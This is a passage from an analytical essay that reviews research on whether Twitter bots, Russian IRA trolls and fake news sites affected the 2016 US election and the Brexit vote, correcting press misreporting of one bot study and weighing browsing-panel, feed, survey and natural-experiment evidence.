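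The table shows the same calculation for both votes and both versions of the paper. A minus sign means bots lowered Trump's share.

| | US, 2018 version | US, 2021 version | Brexit, 2018 version | Brexit, 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tweets for Trump or Leave on the eve of the vote | 48.42% | 48.09% | 62.76% | 62.76% |
| The same without bots' shocks | 53.89% | 54.13% | 60.69% | 60.69% |
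| Difference due to bots, in points | −5.47 | −6.04 | +2.07 | +2.07 |
| Slope used | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Effect on the vote, in points | −3.23 | −3.62 | +1.76 | +1.12 |

The economists print the American results without the minus sign.

Taken literally, the calculation implies that bots cost Trump votes and that he would have won by more without them. He received 48.9 per cent of the two-party vote, and adding 3.23 points gives 52.1 per cent, a popular-vote lead of more than four points.

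In the Brexit calculation, bots did help the winning side, but not by enough to change the result. Leave won 51.9 per cent of the vote, and subtracting the 1.76 points attributed to bots gives 50.1 per cent. The economists nevertheless wrote that the difference could have been large enough to influence the outcome.

### How the press reported it

The sentence that gives the American figure is easy to misread because it does not specify which candidate the bots helped. The economists write that the gap between the two tweet shares suggests that 3.23 points "of the actual vote could be rationalized with the influence of bots". Three sentences earlier they remark that bots had helped Clinton, but the sentence directly before the figure is about an increase in pro-Trump votes.

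On 22 May 2018, Bloomberg's *Twitter Bots Helped Trump and Brexit Win, Economic Study Says* reported that bots might explain "3.23 percentage points of the actual vote for Trump". The economists' sentence does not include the words "for Trump". The headline gave the correct direction of the effect for Brexit but the wrong one for Trump. The National's *Twitter bots may have helped Trump and Brexit, study says* carried nearly the same text.

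Other outlets relied on Bloomberg and dropped some of its caution. Metro wrote that automated tweets "were responsible for adding 3.23 percentage points" to Trump's total. Wyrich, in the Daily Dot, wrote that bots might have increased Trump's vote by that amount. Comic Sands blamed "Russian Twitter bots" and suggested they may have decided the result. The working paper counts tweets from accounts with Russian as their profile language, but its vote calculation covers all the bots, whoever ran them. Even Kreil, who thinks the research is worthless, describes the figure as a shift towards Trump.

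Mother Jones' *What Effect Do Twitter Bots Have on Elections?* (2018) is the exception. Its writer doubted a claim that Russian bots had taken three points from Clinton, so he read the paper. He found that its calculation implied the bots had helped Clinton, and joked that Trump would finally have an excuse for losing the popular vote.

The economists share some of the blame. In a sentence that Bloomberg quoted, they said the effect of bots was "likely marginal but possibly large enough to affect the outcomes" of both votes. Their US calculation doesn't support this, because they estimated that bots had helped Clinton, who lost. They repeated the claim in a summary for VoxEU, a website where economists explain their research, without giving the figure or which candidate it favored. Neither they nor Bloomberg appears to have published a correction. In the 2021 version, they still estimate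 that bots helped Clinton, adding the words "in our calculations", and do not mention the press reports.

Talavera was more cautious when Byline, a news site, asked him how much bots affect voters. He said researchers would need two similar samples of the British public, one exposed to many bot tweets and one as a control group, and added, "We cannot measure that at present." He also said it was nearly impossible for his team to find out who had used the bots, or why.

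### A correlation between states

The vote calculation lacks Talavera's control group. The slope of 0.59 comes from comparing states where people already held different opinions. Wyoming has more Trump supporters than Vermont, so it produces a larger share of both pro-Trump tweets and Trump votes. Kreil objects that tweets reflect the opinions people already have, and that a correlation of this kind doesn't show that the tweets changed any votes.

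Suppose that a state has 100 Trump supporters and 100 Clinton supporters on Twitter, and each tweets once, so half of the tweets are pro-Trump. If bots then prompt 20 of the Trump supporters to tweet again, the pro-Trump share rises to 120 out of 220, or 54.5 per cent. Multiplying that 4.5-point rise by 0.59 gives Trump another 2.7 points of the vote, even though nobody has changed their mind. The economists found that people respond mostly to bots they agree with, so this example is more realistic than one in which bots persuade people to switch sides.

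One possible defence is that tweets from real supporters might persuade their friends, or make a candidate look popular enough to attract others, so that some of the extra tweets would turn into votes. But the data don't show how many. In the 2021 version, the economists say that the correlations "are not causal" and do not measure persuasion, but argue that they can still use them for prediction. They can as long as tweets and votes keep moving together, but once bots change the number of tweets without changing opinions, the old relationship no longer predicts the vote.

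Even as a correlation, the slope is imprecise. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate might be off by chance, is 0.20, so the true slope could plausibly be from about 0.2 to nearly 1. That range implies a vote effect of about 1.1 to 5.3 points, before counting any uncertainty in the no-bot share. Another weakness is that the economists selected tweets by keyword and language, so the national share probably includes people in Britain or Canada who could not vote.

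### The choice of a single day

The whole vote calculation uses tweets from 7 November, an unusual day. Over the two months, 63 per cent of the tweets that took a side were pro-Trump, and on most days they outnumbered the pro-Clinton tweets. About five days before the vote, pro-Clinton tweets rose steeply and overtook the pro-Trump ones. The negative sign depends on how much of that surge the model attributes to bots.

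Mother Jones points out that the paper's charts look different over a longer period. In the last two weeks before the vote, pro-Trump tweets dwindle in the counterfactual but stay fairly strong in the real data, which suggests that bots were keeping them up. A calculation based on those two weeks might have shown a gain for Trump. The writer concludes that the effect is small, random and dependent on the details of the model, and that the paper offers no evidence that only traffic on the last day matters.

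There is no obvious reason why it would. Millions of Americans had already voted by 7 November, and most of the others had presumably made up their minds. The choice would make sense if tweets served mainly as a last reminder to vote, but the economists do not argue this.

### What changed in 2021

The paper appeared in the *European Economic Review* after comments from journal editors and referees. In the published version, the vote calculation is in an online appendix instead of the main text, and the American effect is 3.62 points, up from 3.23. The economists also lowered the thresholds for counting an account as a bot, which probably explains why the tweet shares changed.

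The Brexit slope changed much more. In 2018 it was 0.85 with a standard error of 0.04, which would be a remarkably tight fit. The 2021 chart gives 0.51 with a standard error of 0.50, so the data are compatible with no relationship. The appendix does not explain the change, and its calculation uses a slope of 0.54 instead of 0.51. The 2018 chart looks wrong because its scale for the Leave vote starts at 50 per cent, although Scotland, London and Northern Ireland all voted to remain. The 2021 scale starts at 40.

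The economists also softened their main claim. The 2018 abstract ended by saying the aggressive use of bots, together with divided social media and emotional messages, "could contribute to the vote outcomes". The 2021 abstract replaced that last phrase with "could enhance political polarization". In the conclusion, the economists dropped a line about bots marginally contributing to the two results and wrote instead that they cannot determine causal effects beyond reasonable doubt, because they only observed what happened and ran no experiment. The title stayed the same, and people who cite the 3.23 points are still citing the 2018 version.

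A later version of the paper added an analysis that comes closer to measuring persuasion than anything in the first. Among the 14,124 American human accounts that had written at least 20 original tweets, the economists looked for users who had "switched sides". These users had posted an original tweet for one candidate, then retweeted a bot that supported the other, then posted an original tweet for that other candidate. About 6 per cent, or roughly 850 accounts, had done this at least once.

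That is a small share, and even 6 per cent probably overstates the bots' effect. A person who retweets the other side's message may already have changed their mind for reasons unrelated to the bot. There is no comparison with people who retweeted a human supporter of the other side, so the figure cannot show whether bots made a difference. The economists do not report how many users moved towards Trump and how many towards Clinton. Because the data run until 8 December, a Clinton supporter who retweeted a pro-Trump bot and then posted "#TrumpWon" in despair would also have counted as switching sides.

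## Who saw fake news before the vote

Bots could have changed votes only if voters saw what the bots were spreading. The best-known studies of what voters saw recorded the websites people visited or the links in their Twitter feeds, or asked which headlines they remembered. These studies did not measure contact with bots, and their results rarely show whether a bot had passed a story on.

People cite these studies in arguments about bots because bots also appear to have spread fake news. Shao and colleagues attributed 31 per cent of a sample of tweets linking to low-credibility articles to likely bots, so the number of people who visited sites publishing such articles gives a rough idea of the audience for the bots' material. That number excludes anyone who read a bot's tweet without clicking, and it does not cover hashtags or inflated retweet counts.

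### Browsing records from 2,525 people

The most detailed evidence comes from research that the political scientists Guess, Nyhan and Reifler published in two versions. The first was a 2018 working paper, *Selective Exposure to Misinformation*. They used a panel run by the polling firm YouGov, whose members had agreed to install software that logged the pages they opened in any browser on their computer. The records run from 7 October to 14 November 2016, covering the last month of the campaign and the six days after the vote. YouGov also surveyed the members in late October, so the researchers knew which candidate each person supported.

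The researchers had full records for 2,525 people and weighted them to resemble the adult population. The panel still leaned towards Clinton, with 42 per cent supporting her and 33 per cent supporting Trump. The main analysis excludes phones because few members supplied phone data and those records did not show which articles people had opened. People willing to let a company log their browsing may also be unusual, although a separate YouGov survey found that panel members were about as worried about online privacy as other respondents.

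To identify fake news sites, the researchers started with false stories that Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) had collected from fact-checkers for *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*. They kept sites that had published at least two of the stories if at least 80 per cent of the site's false stories favoured the same candidate. They then dropped any site that earlier research had classified as covering "hard news", meaning politics and world affairs, to focus on the new sites that had sprung up around the election. This removed Breitbart, Infowars and the Daily Caller. Of the 92 sites left, 87 were pro-Trump and five were pro-Clinton.

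By this definition, about one in four American adults visited a fake news site during those weeks. Almost six in ten of the visits came from the 10 per cent of people with the most conservative information diets. The researchers measured each person's diet by averaging the political slant of the news sites they visited, based on whether liberals or conservatives shared each site more on Facebook.

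Guess, Nyhan and Reifler published the final version, *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2020. It used the same panel and weeks but a much longer list of 490 "untrustworthy" sites, which now included Infowars. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues had compiled the list for *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019) by combining existing lists of fake news publishers with sites whose editorial practices they had judged themselves.

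| | 2018 working paper | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Sites counted | 92 | 490 |
| Adults who visited at least one | 27.4% | 44.3% |
| Average share of the news articles people read | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Trump supporters who visited a pro-Trump or conservative one | 40% | 56.7% |
| Clinton supporters who visited a pro-Trump or conservative one | 15% | 27.7% |
| Where most visits came from | 58.9% from the most conservative tenth | 62% from the most conservative fifth |

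The estimates of reach differ because the papers used different lists of sites. Somebody who opened a single Infowars page in the 39 days counts as a visitor in the 2020 paper but not in the 2018 working paper. Estimates of how much people read can also depend heavily on one site. In the working paper, Trump supporters read about 13 more pro-Trump articles than Clinton supporters did, after adjusting for age, education and similar traits. Leaving out the Independent Journal Review cut the gap to about seven.

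Not everything on these sites was false. In the 2020 article, Guess and colleagues report that over 93 per cent of the fact-checked articles from their listed sites were false, but fact-checkers choose articles that look suspicious. Allcott and Gentzkow drew a random sample of articles from 65 fake news sites and judged just under 55 per cent to be false. In the Scientific American story *"Fake News" Web Sites May Not Have a Major Effect on Elections*, Nyhan called the content worrisome but "only a small fraction of most people's information".

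### How an average hides the heavy readers

In the 2018 data, the average adult opened 5.45 articles on fake news sites, but about 73% of adults opened none. The 10% with the most conservative information diets opened about 59% of the articles. About seven in ten people in that group visited a fake news site, and those who did averaged nearly 50 articles each. The other 90% of adults averaged about 2.5 articles each, including those who opened none.

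The reading is spread a little more widely when measured with the longer list of sites. In the 2020 article, untrustworthy conservative sites supplied 20.9 per cent of the news read by the most conservative tenth of people and 18.1 per cent for the next tenth. The share in the other eight groups ranged from 0.3 to 6.2 per cent. People aged 60 and over read more of this material than younger people with similar politics.

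The heavy readers also read other news. Among Trump supporters, 79.8 per cent of those who read the most ordinary news also visited an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 30.9 per cent of those who read the least. Visitors spent an average of 64 seconds on each untrustworthy page and 42 seconds on each page from a hard news site, although browsing records cannot show whether they believed what they read.

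### Facebook, Twitter and the fact-checkers

The software did not record which link brought a reader to a page, so Guess and colleagues looked at the last three pages each person had opened in the 30 seconds before the visit.

| Page opened just before | Visits to untrustworthy sites | Visits to hard news sites |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Webmail, such as Gmail | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| Google | 3.3% | 6.2% |
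| Twitter | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Among Trump supporters, 74.4 per cent of the heaviest Facebook users visited an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 39.6 per cent of the lightest users. Some of that gap may arise because heavy Facebook users also spend a lot of time online generally. However, traffic data from the web-analytics firm Alexa also suggest that social media was an important route to fake news. Allcott and Gentzkow report that it supplied 41.8 per cent of visits to 65 fake news sites around the election but only 10.1 per cent of visits to the leading news sites.

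The Twitter row matters most for the bot claim because the well-known estimates of bot numbers all concern Twitter. Only 1 per cent of visits to untrustworthy sites came straight after a Twitter page. The true share could be higher, since these records leave out phones, and a story that spread on Twitter could have reached its readers later through Facebook. Still, 1 per cent is hard to reconcile with the idea that Twitter bots drove large numbers of voters to fake news sites.

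Fact-checks rarely reached the people who read false articles. About a quarter of adults read at least one article from the four large fact-checking sites during the study. Among the 44.3 per cent who visited an untrustworthy site, fewer than half read a fact-check from those four sites. The researchers matched some false articles to the fact-checks that debunked them. Of the 111 people who had read at least one of these false articles, three had read the matching fact-check. Others may have heard a correction from a friend or a news programme, which the browsing records would not include.

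### The links in voters' Twitter feeds

Browsing records miss stories that people scroll past. Grinberg and colleagues therefore estimated what appeared in the Twitter feeds of registered voters between 1 August and 6 December 2016.

The researchers began with nearly two million voter records, choosing people whose first and last name together were unique in their state. They searched about 290 million Twitter accounts for each name. They treated an account as the voter's if the search returned no more than ten accounts, all with a recognisable location, and it was the only one in the voter's state. This matched about 1 per cent of the voters, and further filtering left 16,442. As a check, two people judged the account holders' age, race and sex from profile photographs. Their judgements agreed with the voter records 97 per cent of the time on sex and 94 per cent on race.

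Grinberg and colleagues also tried to remove bots from their panel. BotOrNot gave 141 accounts a score of at least 0.7, but most of those the researchers spot-checked seemed to belong to the people in the profiles, many of whom had professional websites. The researchers examined 15 of the most active accounts in detail and restored them all. In this small test on American voters in 2016, BotOrNot mostly flagged humans, as was likely in a panel with so few bots, even though the cut-off was stricter than Bessi and Ferrara's.

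The researchers then counted political tweets that linked to outside websites and were posted by any account a panel member followed. They call each tweet a potential exposure because people don't see everything in their feeds. Earlier research suggested that they see about 5 per cent.

Links to fake news sources made up 5.0 per cent of all potential exposures, but 1 per cent of the panel, about 164 people, accounted for 80 per cent of the potential exposures to fake news. Sharing was even more concentrated, with 16 people posting 79.8 per cent of the panel's fake news links. Exposures to tweets from the Internet Research Agency were similarly concentrated, with 1 per cent of users accounting for 70 per cent of them, according to *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*.

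Here too, the average is much higher than the typical member's exposure. Without the most extreme accounts, panel members had an average of 204 potential exposures to fake news sources in the last month of the campaign, of which they saw about ten, assuming they saw 5 per cent. The median member outside the extreme groups had only ten potential exposures in the whole four months, which is half a tweet seen at the same rate. About 39 per cent of the panel had none. These figures are rough because the researchers had a tenth of all tweets and multiplied their counts by ten, so a count of ten means they found one tweet.

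The 80 per cent figure for exposure probably overstates how concentrated actual reading was. The median "superconsumer" of fake news followed so many busy accounts that almost 4,700 political links appeared in their feed each day. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 13 hours. Superconsumers must have missed nearly all of these links, while someone with a quiet feed could have seen most of theirs.

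The 16 heavy sharers are the most bot-like accounts in these data. They tweeted a median of 71 times a day, compared with 0.1 for the whole panel, and most of their political posts were retweets. They were disproportionately Republican, female and over 50. Grinberg and colleagues think many of the most extreme accounts were "cyborgs", but they belonged to American voters and seem much more like Nina Tomasieski's account than a botnet. The sharing figures cover only this panel of real voters, so they don't measure how much fake news came from bots across Twitter.

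Fake news sources made up at least 5 per cent of the political links in the feeds of 16.3 per cent of people on the right, compared with 2.5 per cent of those on the left. Voters in swing states saw more fake news than others, but the difference was less than one percentage point.

### What people remembered

Allcott and Gentzkow took a third approach, surveying 1,208 adults online in the last week of November 2016. They showed each person 15 headlines and asked whether respondents remembered seeing each story before the election and whether they had believed it. Some headlines were true, some were false stories that had circulated, and some were false stories the economists had invented for the survey, which nobody could have seen.

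About 15 per cent of people said they remembered seeing the average fake story that had actually circulated, and about 14 per cent said they remembered the average one invented for the survey. About 8 per cent said they had seen and believed the story in both cases. Most of the apparent memories were therefore probably mistakes. People seem to assume they have read something if it sounds plausible. Without the invented headlines, the survey would have suggested that false stories had reached far more people.

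The unrounded difference was 1.2 percentage points, which Allcott and Gentzkow treat as the share of adults who really saw and remembered a story. The false stories in the survey averaged 386,000 Facebook shares, which works out to about 0.03 remembered stories per adult for every million shares. The 156 false stories in their collection had 38 million shares in total, so at that rate the average adult remembered about 1.14 of them. Pro-Trump stories accounted for 30 million of the shares.

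The estimate is uncertain. It assumes that the invented headlines were as plausible as the real ones and that recall rises in proportion to shares, and it excludes stories that people saw and forgot. The survey's margin of error extended up to a difference of 2.9 points, or nearly three stories per adult, and included zero if it was the same on both sides. Estimates from web traffic ranged from 0.64 to three visits per adult. Although the methods have different weaknesses, both give a small average, somewhere between one story and several.

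### The same measurement in 2020

Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, repeated the browsing study four years later with 1,151 members of the YouGov panel. They found less exposure to such sites than the earlier study had, even though they included phones and used a list of 1,796 sites, more than three times as long as the earlier list.

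| | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who visited at least one untrustworthy site | 44.3% | 26.2% |
| Average visits by those who did | 32.1 | 22.8 |
| Average time per visit | 64 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Visits just after Facebook | 15.1% | 5.6% |

Visits to ordinary news sites hardly changed, so the decline was not part of a general loss of interest in news. Fact-checking sites did not explain it either, because only about half as many people visited them as in 2016. Among people with the most conservative news diets, the share who visited an untrustworthy site did not fall significantly.

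Moore and colleagues suggest that people may instead have seen false stories in places that browsing records do not cover, such as phone apps, or read headlines on Facebook without clicking. Their records also end a week after the election, so they miss most of the false claims of fraud that followed. Fewer people visited the sites in 2020, but the number who saw false claims may not have fallen.

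A slightly larger share of visits to unreliable sites followed a visit to Google in 2020 than in 2016, but search engines seldom lead people to these sites by accident. A later study, *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, found that people went on to an unreliable site in about 93 per cent of searches aimed at finding one and in 0.3 per cent of other searches.

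### Why it matters that the readers were already partisans

The 2016 data suggest that a small group of committed Trump supporters read most of the fake news, so it reached few voters it could convert. In the most conservative tenth of the panel, 89 per cent preferred Trump to Clinton. In the 2018 working paper, Trump supporters read an average of 13.1 pro-Trump fake news articles and Clinton supporters read 0.51.

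Partisan readers could still matter if false stories raised their turnout. The researchers asked about candidates in late October, so the comparison would count anyone false stories had won over earlier that month as a Trump supporter who liked reading them. It also omits the 24 per cent of the panel who supported neither main candidate, a group that probably included most of the voters still open to persuasion.

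To judge the possible effect on votes, Allcott and Gentzkow borrowed an estimate that one extra television advertisement shifts vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a false story were as persuasive as an advertisement, 1.14 stories per adult would have moved the vote by about 0.02 points. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.76 points, more than 30 times that shift, or about 17 times the change in the margin if every affected voter had switched from Clinton to him. The economists note that one of the most widely shared false stories, that the Pope had endorsed Trump, would surprise people more than an ordinary advertisement. But they also counted stories that readers did not believe and made no allowance for the many readers who already supported Trump. They say they are not judging whether fake news decided the election.

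In a 2020 article, Guess and colleagues looked for an effect by testing whether visits to untrustworthy conservative sites between 7 and 21 October predicted support for Trump in the survey that followed, controlling for whom people had supported in July. Visitors were an estimated five percentage points more likely to support him, but the margin of error ran from one point less likely to 11 points more likely. Official voter records showed that visitors were also an estimated four points more likely to vote, with a range from two points less likely to 10 points more likely.

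The study's results rule out only very large effects, of about ten percentage points on support for Trump or nine on turnout, so they are too imprecise to settle whether fake news decided the election. If 40 per cent of voters visited fake news sites and the visits made them two points more likely to vote for Trump, the effect would have been too small for the study to detect. It would still have added 0.8 points to his vote, more than his margin in Michigan, Wisconsin or Pennsylvania.

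## Whether what people saw changed their votes

People choose which accounts they follow, so Trump's voters could have seen more posts from bots than other people did even if the posts changed no votes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 Twitter users had posts from bots in their feeds, and that 90 of those 100 voted for Trump, compared with 400 of the other 900. Trump's support would be about twice as high in the first group. But if the posts travelled through accounts that his supporters already followed, those 90 people may have decided to vote for him before they saw any.

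Researchers can get closer to measuring an effect with a panel, in which they question the same people more than once. A woman who preferred Trump in April and voted for him in November did not change her choice, however many bots she saw in between. Panels are less reliable for people who were already changing their minds. A Republican who opposed Trump in the primaries might come to support him over the summer and, as a result, start following his loudest supporters, including bots. The panel would record both the bot posts he saw and his changed vote, and the bots would wrongly appear to have caused the change.

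An experiment avoids this problem because researchers randomly choose who sees the message, so the two groups differ beforehand only by chance. Sending fake propaganda to randomly chosen voters in 2016 would have been unethical. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to politics exposes some people to a message more than others.

The main studies of the 2016 election that use these methods cover the IRA's accounts or Twitter as a whole, so they provide only indirect evidence about social bots.

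### Following the same voters

The closest look at individual voters is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, which the political scientist Gregory Eady and five colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2023. YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users three times between April 2016 and just before the election, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected everything that the accounts these people followed had posted in the eight months before election day, some 1.2 billion tweets, and identified the posts from accounts that Twitter had linked to the IRA.

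About 63 per cent of the panel had at least one IRA post in their feed, which Eady and colleagues scale up to 32 million Americans. But posts from politicians and the news media far outnumbered IRA posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average panel member's feed contained about four IRA posts a day, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media.

The average of four posts a day misrepresents nearly everyone in the panel, because the most exposed tenth accounted for 98 per cent of the exposures. If exposure was as uneven in the last month as over the whole period, the other nine-tenths had an IRA post in their feed about once every eleven days. Most exposures came through ordinary users who had retweeted the IRA. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents.

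Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers in April with their answers in late October. The survey covered eight issues, including the border wall and tariffs on China, and asked where the two candidates stood on each. People with more IRA posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. In all but one of 18 estimates, the researchers could rule out a link larger than 0.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. An effect of 0.2 would be modest, but experiments with televised issue advertisements have found effects of about 0.01, which this study could easily have missed.

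Researchers estimated how a survey panel would have voted if nobody had seen a post from Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA). Compared with that estimate, the panel's actual exposure was associated with a vote share for Trump 0.18 percentage points lower, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. A broader measure also counted people who had left the candidate they supported in April to back a third party or stay at home, as the IRA had urged some Clinton voters to do. On that measure, the estimate was 0.4 points against Trump.

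The method may be slightly biased against finding a gain for Trump. The people with the most IRA posts in their feeds were strong Republicans, most of whom presumably already preferred him to Clinton in April and so could not switch to him later. Eady and colleagues got much the same result when they adjusted for each person's April preference, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. They also say that their data cannot prove causation.

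Eady and colleagues compare the upper limit of their estimate with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, which they call his narrowest, though Michigan's was narrower. Taken at face value, that limit would mean that 0.78 per cent of Twitter users switched from Clinton to Trump. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin among Twitter users would have moved by 1.56 points. About 21 per cent of adults used Twitter, so if they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the margin among all voters would have moved by about 0.33 points. That is more than Trump's margin in Michigan (0.22 points) but less than half his margins in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Clinton needed all three states to win. The calculation assumes that the effect was the same across the country and limited to people with Twitter accounts.

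The study covers only tweets, so it leaves out the IRA's Facebook and Instagram posts and the hacked emails. It also leaves out the far more numerous bots whose owners nobody has identified.

An earlier panel study had a similar result, based on weaker evidence. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) used surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. YouGov surveyed them in October and November 2017, a year after the election. About 19 per cent had at some point had contact with an IRA account, for instance by liking its tweets or following someone who mentioned it.

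The main comparison was between 44 people whose first contact fell between the two surveys and 1,106 who had none. The researchers measured six things:

- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- whether they would mind a member of it as a colleague or in-law
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their views on ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
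- how many of those accounts were on their own side

Contact with the IRA had no significant effect on any of them.

The comparison included just 44 people who had been in contact, so it could detect only large effects. A second analysis ran from February 2016 to April 2018 and included 213 people who had been in contact, but could use only the question about ideology. It also found no effect.

A more awkward problem is that Bail and colleagues could not count people who had seen an IRA message because a friend retweeted it, since Twitter had deleted the IRA's tweets and every retweet of them. In Eady's panel, retweets by friends were the main way people saw IRA posts in 2016. Some of the 1,106 people in the comparison group had therefore probably seen IRA posts too, which would make any effect look smaller. Bail and colleagues think the missing data would not change their findings, because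 people in their data mentioned IRA accounts far more often than they retweeted them.

The researchers observed little contact with IRA accounts. Among people who had any, these accounts received 0.1 per cent of their likes, mentions and retweets. The best predictor of contact was following political accounts almost entirely on one's own side, so the IRA mostly reached people who were largely persuaded already. The researchers stress that they cannot tell whether the IRA influenced the 2016 election. Their sample included no independents, and they had no record of votes.

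Their surveys came from an earlier experiment, published as *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. The researchers had paid randomly chosen participants to follow a bot they had built, which showed them messages from leading figures on the opposing side. A bot can evidently affect people who are paid to follow it, though judging by the title it can push them away from the message.

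### The evidence that the IRA moved opinion

The most direct statistical evidence for an effect comes from opinion polls. *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (Ruck 2019) compared polls during 2016 with the number of likes and retweets that the IRA's tweets received. It used a vector autoregression, a method that predicts each series from the past values of both. If last week's retweets improve the prediction of this week's polls, but last week's polls do not improve the prediction of this week's retweets, then changes in retweets precede changes in the polls.

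Every 25,000 extra retweets of Internet Research Agency (IRA) tweets were followed about a week later by a rise of about 1 per cent in Trump's poll numbers, according to an article Ruck wrote for general readers. The result held after accounting for the popularity of Trump's own tweets. Clinton's numbers did not respond, which surprised Ruck because so much of the IRA's material attacked her.

This is causality only in Granger's sense, the same limited sense that Gorodnichenko and colleagues claimed for bots and tweets. Campaign events alone could produce the pattern. If a terrorist attack or a good debate excites conservatives, they may immediately retweet posts they agree with, including the IRA's, while polls take several days to conduct and publish. Retweets would then rise before the polls changed, even if they had no effect on the polls. Ruck notes that the IRA's tweets ran parallel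 to the major political events of the year.

The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt it. If 1 per cent means one point of the vote, it represents about 1.36 million of the 136 million people who voted, or 54 people for each of the 25,000 retweets. The median human account in Rizoiu's data on the first debate had 253 followers, and Grinberg and colleagues assumed that people see about 5 per cent of what appears in their feeds. On those figures, a typical retweet reached about 13 people. Some retweeters had far larger audiences, but those audiences also included foreigners, bots and people who had already decided to vote for Trump. The retweets seem much more likely to have tracked the polls than to have driven them.

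Ruck calls the IRA's accounts "Twitter bots" in his abstract and trolls in his article. "Trolls" is more accurate, so even a sound result would be evidence about paid staff rather than bots.

The timing of Russian holidays offers a better test of whether trolling changed American opinion. According to *Russian Holidays Predict Troll Activity 2015-2017*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, the IRA's English-language trolling fell by 35 per cent on Russian holidays, and by a smaller amount when St Petersburg was cold. American opinion has no obvious reason of its own to follow the Russian calendar, so if some measure of it dipped after those holidays and at no other time, the dip would be hard to blame on campaign news. A year has few holidays, though, and polls are noisy, so the test could probably detect only a large effect.

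Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the best-known case that Russia's help mattered in her 2018 book *Cyberwar*. A summary from her own school, the Annenberg School for Communication's *In Cyberwar, Jamieson Argues Russians Helped Secure Trump’s Victory*, describes her conclusion as likely but not certain.

Jamieson gave a shorter version of the argument in a lecture, published as *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016* (Jamieson, 2019). As the election approached, up to one in eight voters had not chosen a candidate, an unusually large share. Media research has found that people come to think the subjects that dominate the news are important, and that undecided voters weigh those subjects when they choose. In her studies of the 2000 and 2008 elections, candidates who received more negative coverage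 than their opponents tended to lose support. So if the Russians tilted the last month's coverage against Clinton, she probably lost votes as a result, and about 78,000 votes in three states would have been enough to change the outcome.

Jamieson's best example is the afternoon of Friday 7 October. At 3:00 p.m. the government announced that Russia had directed the hacking of American emails. At about 4:05 *The Washington Post* published the *Access Hollywood* tape, on which Trump boasted about grabbing women. At 4:32 WikiLeaks released the first of the emails stolen from John Podesta. Jamieson argues that the emails pushed the finding about Russia out of the news and gave reporters damaging material about Clinton to report alongside the tape.

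There is evidence for each step in this argument, but most of it comes from other elections. The research on news coverage, for example, found an average correlation of 0.51 between the issues that news organisations cover most and those that people rank as most important, but people can rank an issue highly without changing their vote. As Ruck points out, late deciders did favour Trump. But they had also just heard that the FBI was looking again at Clinton's emails, and nobody can tell from the totals which news influenced them.

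Jamieson relies mainly on stolen emails that professional journalists reported to a mass audience. The IRA's staff come second, and bots appear only as helpers that directed attention to the hacked material. Someone could therefore accept her case about the emails and still think that the bots made no difference. One of her examples of this help, a tweet by @TEN_GOP about the murdered Democratic employee Seth Rich, dates from May 2017, six months after the vote.

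### What Twitter as a whole did to Trump's vote

The economists Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz used Twitter's early spread as a natural experiment. In March 2007, when the company was a year old and almost unknown, it put up screens in the hallways of South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, and let people sign up by text message. Twitter's growth rate quadrupled. Festival-goers kept using it after they went home, their neighbours joined because there were now people to follow, and counties that gained users early in 2007 still had more of them years later.

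Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, counted the followers of the festival's Twitter account in each county who had joined Twitter during that month. They adjusted for the number of followers who had joined before the festival, to avoid comparing counties where many people were interested in the festival with counties where few were. The earlier joiners presumably had similar tastes, but their numbers did not predict how many people in a county used Twitter later.

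The estimate comes from dividing the difference in Trump's vote by the difference in Twitter use. A county with 10 per cent more followers from March 2007 had about 5.2 per cent more Twitter users in 2014 and 2015, and Trump's vote share there in 2016 was about 0.11 percentage points lower. If the extra followers affected votes only by increasing the number of Twitter users, then 5.2 per cent more users lowered his share by 0.11 points, and 10 per cent more users would lower it by 0.21.

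Twitter therefore lowered Trump's vote share. The effect was nearly the same in 2020, and the published version by Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, has the same main estimates. They estimate that 30 per cent more Twitter users would have lowered Trump's share by 0.63 points. That would have cut his margin by about 1.26 points, enough to reverse the result in all three deciding states.

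The natural experiment stands up well to checks. Early interest in five other festivals, including Burning Man and Coachella, predicted neither Twitter use nor votes. Counties with a head start on Twitter had voted no differently from others in presidential elections as far back as 1924, nor did they in the 2016 congressional elections. Survey data suggest that independents and moderates accounted for most of the change. Fujiwara and colleagues think that Trump's own tweets may have put these voters off, or that other people's tweets about him may have persuaded them.

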